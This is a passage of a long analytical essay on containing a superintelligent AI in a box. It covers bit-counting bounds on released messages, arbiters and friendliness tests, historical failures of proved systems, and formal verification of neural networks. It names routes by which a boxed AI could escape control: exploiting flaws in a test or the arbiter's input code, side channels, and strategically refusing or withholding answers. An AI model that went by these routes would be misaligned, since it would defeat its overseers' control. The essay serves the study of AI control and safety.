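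Kwa and colleagues tested two models, one small and one medium-sized, of the kind companies use to score a language model's answers. The scores looked light-tailed on most samples, and a search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains. These results are encouraging for ordinary training. But random samples seldom contain a one-in-a-billion bug, and an AI that can read the test doesn't have to find the bug by sampling.

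### Counting what the AI can choose

Containment allows a simpler guarantee, which doesn't depend on the distribution of errors. If the operators release k bits, the AI can choose among at most 2ᵏ messages. Its effect outside the box is therefore one of at most 2ᵏ outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the operators' procedures already allow.

This limits how much the AI's intelligence can increase the risk. Suppose a message of k random bits would lead to a catastrophe with probability p. Since p is the average over all 2ᵏ messages, no single message can have a probability greater than 2ᵏ × p. The following table assumes that p is one in a billion:

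| Bits released | Possible messages | Upper limit on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in a million |
| 20 | About a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | About a billion | No useful limit |
| 256 | About 10⁷⁷ | No useful limit |

The argument needs no computational assumption, but the box must have no other output. This means the AI must not be able to affect when the message appears, and a refusal to answer counts as one of the messages. Bits from repeated runs add up, so a hundred runs that each release 10 bits allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

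The number of bits in a message does not limit the harm it can do. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out any living person. One commenter in 2010 pointed out that even a single bit gives the AI too much control if people need that bit to be 1. The arbiter's verdict is such a bit, because a yes leads the operators to run the successor and read its message. If doing so would be catastrophic, a random verdict would cause a catastrophe half the time, so the formula gives no protection.

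Terrisse's expectation that 256 bits would be too many is consistent with this. That is only 32 characters of plain text, but the AI could choose the most dangerous of about 10⁷⁷ possible messages. For comparison, Terrisse mentioned the Arecibo message, which radio astronomers sent towards a star cluster in 1974. It used 1,679 bits to depict, among other things, a human figure, the solar system and the structure of DNA.

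### Questions with one right answer

The counting bound depends on how many messages the AI can choose from, not on their length. Suppose the operators ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number in ascending order, and the arbiter releases only a correct answer. The answer may contain about 2,000 bits, but the AI controls at most one bit because it can only choose whether to give the answer.

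*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* describes the danger as slack, the AI's freedom to choose among acceptable answers according to its own values. The post proposes an oracle that tries to prove or disprove mathematical statements. A checker examines each proof, and people learn only whether the statement is true, false or unresolved. If the axioms are consistent, the AI can't prove both a statement and its negation, so it has at most two choices, to settle the statement or to leave it unresolved.

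The post also proposes shutting the AI down if it gives up on more than 1 percent of questions. The AI could then withhold at most ten answers across 1,000 questions that it could answer. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose which answers to withhold, so the rule reduces the AI's influence from 1,000 bits to about 78, which is still far too many for the bound in the table to be useful.

Most useful questions have many acceptable answers. If someone asks for a list-sorting program and a proof that it sorts correctly, the AI could supply a program that sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war. The post suggests disguising such questions as puzzles about matching two networks, with the points relabelled at random so that the AI can't tell what its answer will do in the world.

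The post's puzzle is the graph isomorphism problem, which the post wrongly treats as general enough to express every problem with easily checked answers. Nobody has proved that it is, although the related problem of finding one network inside another is general enough. Relabelling also hides only the names of the points. The post itself warns that a superintelligence might recognize the structure of Wikipedia in the questions it is given and work out the rest. One commenter objected that building a safe superintelligent puzzle solver would require solving alignment first.

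Adding random conditions to a question can also remove slack. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that when a problem has many solutions, random conditions on the bits of the answer have a fair chance of leaving exactly one. For example, a condition might require an even number of 1s in randomly chosen positions.

Requiring programs to meet random conditions as well could in principle protect a friendliness test. Suppose 2⁴⁰ programs pass the test and one in a million of them is unsafe. Each random condition eliminates about half of the programs. After 40 conditions, one program is left on average, and the probability that any unsafe program remains is at most one in a million, however intelligent the AI is. Chance now decides which programs are available, so the test's error rate matters again. But the method helps only if nearly all passing programs are safe, and nobody knows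 how to show this for the successors of a superintelligence.

### Why a better box does not relieve the test

The counting bound is most informative when almost nothing leaves the box, but Christiano wanted to get a friendly AI out of the box. In his scheme, the successor stays encrypted and sends a single message, so k is at least the length of that message. A very short message limits the possible harm, but it also limits how much people can learn from a friendly superintelligence.

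If the operators released the successor itself, even a one-megabyte program would be a message of 8 million bits. The AI would have chosen it from about 10 to the power 2.4 million possibilities, and the program's safety would depend entirely on the test. The containment theorem would still be true, but it would not cover the released program.

Good containment may make the test more likely to fail. A box proved secure holds a program of any intelligence, so operators who trust the box have less reason to avoid running a very capable AI for a long time. Suppose one candidate program in a trillion exploits a flaw in the test. An AI that can examine a million random candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a program, while an AI that can examine ten trillion is almost certain to find one. The first AI would be safer, but it might be too weak to design a useful successor.

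People who optimize against an imperfect measure can sometimes avoid trouble by optimizing less. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid the extremal effect. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. The operators of a box can't rely on this, because they don't control how the AI inside searches. They can only limit its computing power and the information they give it.

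A perfect test would not make the AI helpful either. Christiano's follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a brilliant genie that wants to destroy human civilization. The genie is trapped in a bottle and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The filter can block harmful answers, but the genie may still refuse to give good ones.

### Proposed remedies

Participants in the 2010 discussion proposed several ways to avoid false positives. One was to accept many false negatives, as an arbiter does when it rejects every program it can't prove safe. Requiring a proof moves the risk from the arbiter's judgement to the specification, the checker and the axioms. Strictness alone isn't enough, because a test that passes only ten programs is worse than useless if all ten are unsafe. An AI that can find one of them can pass, however few there are.

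False negatives can also do harm indirectly. Another participant suggested that refusing to cooperate might be a hostile AI's best strategy, since the operators might run a similar design again with more resources. Operators may also be tempted to relax a test that keeps rejecting AIs. Each revision gives the AI or its replacement another chance, so the process as a whole selects for whatever eventually passes.

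Another proposal was to ask the AI for less than an entire mind. People could divide the work into subproblems whose answers they can check securely. Christiano suggested asking for a simple explanation of some physical data, in the form of a short program that predicts the data correctly. The arbiter would report only whether the AI had found one. He thought that arbiters simple enough to verify with 2010 methods would already make a boxed AI very useful.

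A sceptic replied that suitable subproblems were likely to be rare. The AI's freedom to choose also adds up when people combine its answers. If it has 100 bits of choice in each of a thousand answers, it has 100,000 bits in the result. Each answer might meet its own specification while the combined result does something that no specification mentioned. The method works best where only one answer meets each specification, or where people can prove that combining safe parts makes a safe whole.

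A third proposal was to use several arbiters. If each of two arbiters has a 50 percent chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the AI has a 25 percent chance of being able to fool both. With ten such arbiters, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. The proposer added that the real figure might be lower, because an output that exploits one arbiter might crash another.

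Another participant doubted that anyone could ever be confident that the flaws were independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that all the arbiters share, and that each arbiter also has enough flaws of its own to bring its total chance of being fooled to 50 percent. The AI then has about a 28 percent chance of fooling two arbiters and just over a 10 percent chance of fooling ten, and adding more arbiters can't reduce the risk below 10 percent.

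The same problem can affect safeguards applied in sequence. One participant imagined the AI writing a textbook on friendliness, which successive generations of researchers would each rewrite for the next, breaking any fragile manipulation in the original. Christiano replied that an AI able to hijack a reader's mind could make that reader write a similarly destructive book.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several metrics might weaken Goodhart's law, partly because random errors average out. If 100 metrics have independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is ten times smaller. Averaging does not remove an error that all the metrics share, and an AI could design its output to exploit that error. If separate teams write ten arbiters in ten programming languages but all ten check the same specification, a program that exploits a gap in the specification will pass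 all of them.

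## How proved systems failed after they were built

A theorem about a machine has the form "if these premises hold, the machine has this property". If a premise is false of the machine, the theorem is still true, but it gives no reason to believe that the machine has the property. The machine may still have it by luck. People have been proving theorems about the systems they build since at least the 1940s, and several well-documented failures show which premises were false.

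### A one-time pad that broadcast its messages

During the Second World War, the American army and navy protected their main teletype links with one-time tapes, which work like one-time pads and in theory give perfect secrecy. A Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 combined each message with the key on the tape. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the National Security Agency, a researcher testing a 131-B2 in a Bell laboratory in 1943 noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. When he examined the spikes, he found that he could read the message from them. Crypto Museum, a website about cipher equipment, attributes the spikes to the relays in the attached teletype equipment.

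The army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field, so Bell put engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

Bell then built a shielded and filtered version, but its enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance extremely difficult. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their equipment. The edge of that zone was only 50 feet from the centre, closer than the engineers on Varick Street had been. People forgot the problem after the war, until the CIA rediscovered it on the same machine in 1951 and read text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules required a controlled zone of 200 feet in every direction (a figure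 NSA calls "quite arbitrary"), at least ten teletypes running at once to mask each other, or a waiver.

Every other cipher machine the engineers tested also radiated. They modified some teletypes so that all the relays moved together and each character produced one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving.

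The theorem assumes that an observer sees only the ciphertext. This physical assumption failed because the listeners on Varick Street also received a signal that depended on the message. Terrisse, who cites the 131-B2 as a warning about cryptographic boxes, originally wrote that its messages were readable from more than 800 metres away, but later withdrew the figure because it had no credible source. The NSA mentions half a mile (about 800 metres) or more, but for emissions from information-processing machines in general.

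### Soviet pads with duplicate pages

Soviet diplomats and spies turned their messages into numbers with a codebook and then added numbers from a one-time pad. According to an internal history by NSA (1995), a codebreaker who doesn't have the pads can read such messages only by reproducing the method that generated the pads or by finding pad numbers that someone has used more than once. American codebreakers found reused numbers in a project later called Venona.

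Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA* reports that the organization that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. It sent the copies to users who were far apart, so none of them could notice the duplication (Hatch, 2022). American analysts saw the first signs of reuse in October 1943. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein worked out how to find messages that shared a key, and Meredith Gardner read the first message in 1946.

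Suppose two clerks use the key 7756 to encrypt the code numbers 4821 and 3067, adding digit by digit without carrying. The ciphertexts are 1577 and 0713. Subtracting the second from the first without borrowing gives 1864, which is also the difference between the two code numbers, because the key cancels out. Anyone who correctly guesses one message can then calculate the other. A page from a pad used for routine trade messages sometimes matched a page used by the KGB. The trade message then helped analysts read the KGB's, even though it was of no interest in itself.

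The messages were still hard to read despite the reuse, because the analysts also had to reconstruct the codebooks. When the project ended on 1 October 1980, they had read only about 3,000 of many thousands of messages, often only in part. Cryptologic Almanac says that the messages identified more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence, including several who had passed on atomic secrets. According to NSA, nobody could break the system used for KGB traffic between New York and Moscow from 1939 to 1941.

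The theorem assumes that nobody uses a page twice, and this trust premise failed. No one had to betray the system for this to happen, and the clerks who encrypted the messages followed their instructions. The Soviet services could stop using the duplicate pages, but they could not take back messages that the Americans had already recorded. The operators of a multi-party box would be similarly tempted to reuse random masks, since a long run would use up enormous numbers of them.

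### Verified software

Software with machine-checked proofs is closer to what the builders of a box would use. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a proof that its protocol keeps the copies consistent in a specified sense. The study found 16 bugs:

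| Location | Bugs | Example | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data | Physical |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar tested a condition that was always true at that point | Specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | In certain circumstances, IronFleet's tools accepted incorrect programs | Foundational |

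The 11 bugs in the first row count as failures of physical premises because the machine, including its network and operating system, did not behave as the proof modeled it. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A function that Verdi's developers had proved correct ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind; the proof did not cover memory use. A third bug let a user insert extra commands into a request by including line breaks in it. An AI could attack an arbiter in the same way, through the code that reads the AI's output.

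One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet contained code to ignore the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A verified program could therefore process the same payment twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement.

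Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none, although they knew of many such mistakes in mature unverified systems. The faulty components were typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison would be with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. That is a reasonable point about budgeting, but it does not affect the finding about where the bugs were.

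Tests of compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions, gave similar results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random programs and compares the results from different compilers. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. One of these was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Six of its bugs produced wrong code, including one that made a program treat −1 as greater than 1, and all six were in a part that the proof did not cover.

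Two more CompCert bugs came from its model of a processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor allows only 16 bits for that number, which makes −32,768 the minimum. The model omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected the next program in the chain to catch out-of-range numbers, and it did. A premise can therefore fail without causing harm if another safeguard catches the resulting error.

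Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's verified optimizations, and after about six CPU-years of testing they had found no wrong-code errors anywhere in its development version. Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions and again found nothing. In the second run, though, two unverified compilers also made no mistakes, so random testing may no longer distinguish a proved compiler from a good unproved one. Random testing also does not show how a compiler would fare against a superintelligence, which would choose its test programs deliberately.

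### A published list of premises

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have proved that its code meets its specification. A kernel keeps the programs on a computer apart, so seL4 is a strong candidate for the ordinary sandbox that some readers preferred to Christiano's encrypted box. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premises of the proofs. They include the following:

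- About 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- The developers have identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe.
- The model includes every channel through which information can leak.
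- The logic is consistent and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly.

The developers write of the premise about leaks, "We know this not to be the case." Only the secrecy proof depends on this premise. That proof therefore covers only the channels in the model, and the model does not include timing. If a program takes slightly longer when a secret bit is 1, another program with a clock may learn the bit, and this would not contradict the theorem.

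The assumptions behind seL4's proofs have changed over the years. The original proof (Klein 2009) assumed that the compiler was correct, which the Csmith results suggest was risky. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the finished machine code against the source code, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler. It depends instead on the programs that perform this check, two of which the developers consider less reliable than their main proof assistant. The developers have also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. The seL4 project warns that some properties hold only on certain platforms, and that users may expect behaviour that no proof covers yet.

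Engineers can use such a list to decide what to inspect, though publishing it does not make the premises true. Attackers can also use it to find where the proof offers no protection.

### Side channels and the encrypted box

A side-channel attack exploits a device's timing, power consumption, sound or radiation. One reader objected to Christiano's box because timing attacks break cryptographic protocols that are secure in theory. Christiano replied that the computer running the AI can safely leak information because it never holds the secret key.

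The reply is correct, but it leaves the key holder's device exposed. The 131-B2 was such a device, because it combined the message with the key, and the Signal Corps found it hard to shield.

Decryption could also leak more than the one-bit verdict. In the integer scheme, the device has to calculate a whole remainder to get that bit, and the remainder depends on the computation the AI performed. If the device's timing or power consumption varied with the whole remainder, more than one bit could leak out. The AI would have trouble controlling this signal without knowing the random numbers used in the encryption, but the argument that it can influence at most one bit would no longer be a proof.

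### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for dealing with failures like these. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

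Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand may be too low an estimate for flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best.

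"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Machine-checked proofs remove most errors of calculation but not errors in the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics involved, but their model of the bomb left out the contribution of lithium-7. The 131-B2, an encryption machine, failed in a similar way, because the model of its security left out the electromagnetic signals it gave off, which revealed the messages.

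The main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the RHIC collider in New York put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it calculated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the conclusion held, although the original argument had not justified it.

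*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Cryptographers use similar numbers, such as 2⁻¹²⁸, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In both cases, the chance that the argument doesn't apply to the actual machine is almost certainly much larger than the probability given.

Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, because when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any change is an increase. They also argue that the rule doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, because without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that worries about tiny probabilities are not relevant to AI,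 because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. The rule also applies to the paper that proposes it. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are right, the report's estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in 10 million.

### What a proof guarantees when its premises are uncertain

The same reasoning shows how little a strong theorem can guarantee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theorem limits the probability of a breach to 2⁻¹²⁸ if three premises hold. There is a 1 percent chance that the proof checker has a relevant bug, a 2 percent chance that somebody misuses a key, and a 20 percent chance that the hardware leaks. The probability that at least one premise fails is then at most 23 percent, or about 22.4 percent if the failures are independent (1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80). The proof therefore guarantees only that the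 probability of a breach is no higher than about 23 percent.

Improving the theorem to 2⁻²⁵⁶ would make no noticeable difference. Better shielding that halved the chance of a leak would lower the limit to 13 percent.

The probability of a breach may be well below the 23 percent limit, because a false premise can be harmless, as it was in CompCert's processor model. If one false premise in ten led to a breach, the risk would be about 2.3 percent. But this assumes that nobody is trying to exploit a false premise. A superintelligence that looked for one could push P(X | not A), the probability of a breach when a premise is false, towards 1, and the risk would approach 23 percent.

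### When exchanging premises helps

Replacing one premise with another helps if the new one is less likely to fail, but it also matters whether people would notice a failure in time. The Soviet services didn't notice that their premise had failed, and the Signal Corps learned about the 131-B2 only because a researcher happened to look at an oscilloscope.

Removing a computational assumption can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assumption behind fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has a 10 percent chance of being false. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) does not need this assumption, but suppose there is a 15 percent chance that two parties collude or that two machines leak together. In both designs, the device that prepares the program also has a 2 percent chance of leaking. The chance of failure is then at most 12 percent for FHE and 17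 percent for MPC, although only MPC has a proof that cryptographers would call unconditional. If the FHE assumption had a 25 percent chance of being false, MPC would be the better choice.

Operators can lower the risk by combining protections so that two premises have to fail together. They could encrypt the AI under FHE and have the three parties run the encrypted computation on shares. An observer who defeated the sharing would find only ciphertext. If the two failures are independent, the limit is 0.10 × 0.15 plus the 2 percent for the shared device, or 3.5 percent. However, the slowdowns multiply.

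Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments so that a safety claim doesn't depend on any one of them being right. The 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC has three. The first is that the black holes would decay. The second is that if they didn't, they would keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third is that the survival of dense stars rules out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, although a mistake in the physics they share could undermine more than one.

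### Terrisse's 95 percent

Terrisse guesses that a superintelligence would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a flaw in a proved box, which would put nearly all of the risk in the second term of the formula. Little data supports this figure. The known cases can't provide a failure rate, because historians seldom write about the one-time pads that didn't leak, and because none of the attackers was superintelligent.

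Terrisse's own project soon provided another example. The guess was about a box based on a quantum scheme that Liang published in 2013, and the stated worry was hidden physical signals. But the scheme itself turned out to leak, even though other researchers had cited Liang's paper dozens of times. A machine-checked proof would have exposed the error.

Terrisse considered even a 5 percent chance of containment worth having, but feared that people might take the box as evidence that running a superintelligence was safe. Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit. Suppose an unboxed superintelligence would certainly cause a catastrophe and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody runs one. A box that works 5 percent of the time lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. But if a proved box raised the chance that somebody runs a superintelligence to 11 percent,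 the risk of catastrophe would be about 10.5 percent, higher than with no box.

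## What can be proved about present AI systems

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it, as about any other program. Engineers have done this for networks that advise aircraft or label pictures. Nobody has proved that a leading AI model is safe in any broad sense. Such models are very large, and whether they do harm depends on what happens after they produce an output.

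### How to prove a range of outputs

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose a vehicle brakes whenever the output z of a tiny network is positive. The network receives two sensor readings, x and y, and calculates

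a = ReLU(x − y),

b = ReLU(x + y − 2),

z = 3 + a − 2b.

The engineers want to prove that the vehicle always brakes when x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. They can work out the smallest and largest value that each quantity could have, a method known as interval bounds:

1. x − y is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so a is between 0 and 2.
2. x + y − 2 is at least −1 and at most 1, so b is between 0 and 1.
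3. z is therefore at least 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 and at most 3 + 2 − 0 = 5.

The output is positive for every input in the range. There are infinitely many such inputs, so no finite number of tests could establish this.

The bounds are correct but loose. The true minimum of z is 2, because a and b can't take their worst values together. a is 0 only when x and y are both 1, while b is 1 only when x is 2 and y is 1. If the engineers needed to prove that z is at least 1.5, the calculation above would fail, even though the claim is true. They could prove it by splitting the range of x in half. When x is at most 1.5, b is at most 0.5 and z is at least 2. When x is at least 1.5, a is at least 0.5 and z is at least 1.5.

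Splitting soon requires a lot of computation. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs already gives about a million cases, and a small photograph has thousands of inputs. Modern verifiers therefore use bounds that track how the units depend on the same inputs, and they split cases only where the bounds are too loose. This often works, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can also fail for the program that runs, because computers round floating-point results.

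### Networks that engineers have verified

Katz and colleagues tried their method on an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. The inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, so engineers can write useful specifications as short formulas. One specification limits the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

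Nobody can write a similar formula for "this picture shows a cat", so researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from a chosen one by at most a small amount in each pixel. The proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same cat from another angle. If the network labels the original cat picture a dog, the proof guarantees that it gives the same wrong label to all the slightly altered versions.

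Since 2020, research groups have compared their verifiers in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. The 2022 contest included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and the properties to be verified for it concerned changes to individual pixels. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many.

Language models are hard to prove things about partly because of their size, but also because they are transformers, which multiply quantities calculated from the input by one another. This makes simple bounds loosen quickly. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, a computer can check all 16.8 million inputs. The researchers looked for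 shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the network works, but had difficulty keeping small approximation errors from adding up. The task also has an exact definition of a right answer, which most requests to a language model lack.

### From outputs to outcomes

A proof that the tiny network always brakes doesn't show that the vehicle will stop in time. That depends on the brakes, the road and whoever is standing on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs from outputs to outcomes by combining three parts, each with its own main kind of premise:

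| Part | Function | Example for a vehicle | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world | How the brakes work and how fast pedestrians move | Physical, and trust where the model includes people's conduct |
| Safety specification | Defines acceptable outcomes | The vehicle never hits a pedestrian | Specification |
| Verifier | Proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't | A proof that covers every situation in the model | Foundational |

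The method needs no computational assumption if the verifier produces a complete proof. It doesn't matter how developers built the AI or whether anyone understands its inner workings, as long as the verifier can establish the result. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

The verifier can give guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that a violation is impossible in the model. A sound bound, such as a proof that the probability of a violation is at most one in a million, is weaker but still useful. Some methods only produce an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran forever. When the operators stop the computer, the estimate may be badly wrong because the search may have missed a whole class of failures.

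Specifications are subject to the Goodhart problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate to be safe to use with a strong optimizer. They also require that a system be able to satisfy it completely. For example, a robot can finish the job of keeping a room between 18 and 22 degrees, but if told to make as much money as possible, it always has a reason to do more. This requirement reduces the optimization pressure on the specification but doesn't correct a mistake in it.

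For errors in the world model, they give a simple formula. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI stays safe in the model for n steps. The AI then stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the formula gives about 90 percent for 100,000 steps and 37 percent for a million. At ten steps per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. The formula holds only if ε limits the risk at every step regardless of what happened earlier. An AI that looks for situations in which the model is wrong could raise the true error rate well above the one engineers measured in ordinary use.

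People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check every case. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop and pedestrians never move faster than 3 metres per second. The verifier must check every place within 6 metres of a pedestrian, but it doesn't have to predict which way anyone will walk. If somebody runs, the assumption about speed is false. The engineers could raise the limit to 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter on record, but the car would then have to allow for everyone within 26 metres and might hardly move in a city.

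### The claim that only proof can work

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached, and computer chips run only code that has a valid proof. They expect that most of the powerful code people deploy would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify.

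In one example, terrorists want an AI to help them release a deadly virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesizer and the drones that spread the virus would each require a proof of safety before operating. The terrorists would have to get past every check, and even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem in a sound formal system.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. The theorem states that anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

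The inference is sound for a complete description of a finite computer, since checking every possible state would itself be a proof. (The undecidability results concern programs with unlimited memory.) But this proof might be far too long to write down, so a system can be safe even if no person or machine could ever produce the proof. The theorem also applies only to the description, so it gives no protection against a signal that the description leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the physical side of the problem, listing provably secure hardware and the detection of every physically possible form of tampering among the challenges still to solve.

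### Objections about the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system in the near future. His first example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50 percent and cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40 percent.

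Proofs about biology are harder still. Dickson thinks that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. In 2024, researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that rate would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

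One reader replied under Dickson's post that this argument attacks a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesizers that provably can't produce pathogens on a given list, which doesn't require simulating anybody. The reader is right that this narrower theorem is much more realistic, but it wouldn't protect people from a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and a capable AI might design one.

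Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson in more detail. A model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody knows the temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. It also doesn't need complete starting data, since it can allow for every starting condition within some range.

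Ammann applies this to viruses. A verifier would check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If none of the pairs could let the virus into a cell, the virus couldn't infect anyone. The test would err on the side of safety by rejecting some useful gene therapies.

This calculation is far smaller than Dickson's, but it still depends on biology that people don't fully understand. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proposals in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown. The specification also leaves out some harms. A sequence that lets bacteria make a toxin, or that destroys crops, could kill people without any virus entering a human cell.

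Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI's model might be in a form that people can't read. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that an accurate model of human behaviour might amount to an AGI. Moreover, a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

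Their other reply is harder to dispute. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where people can examine them.

### Short guarantees and their scope

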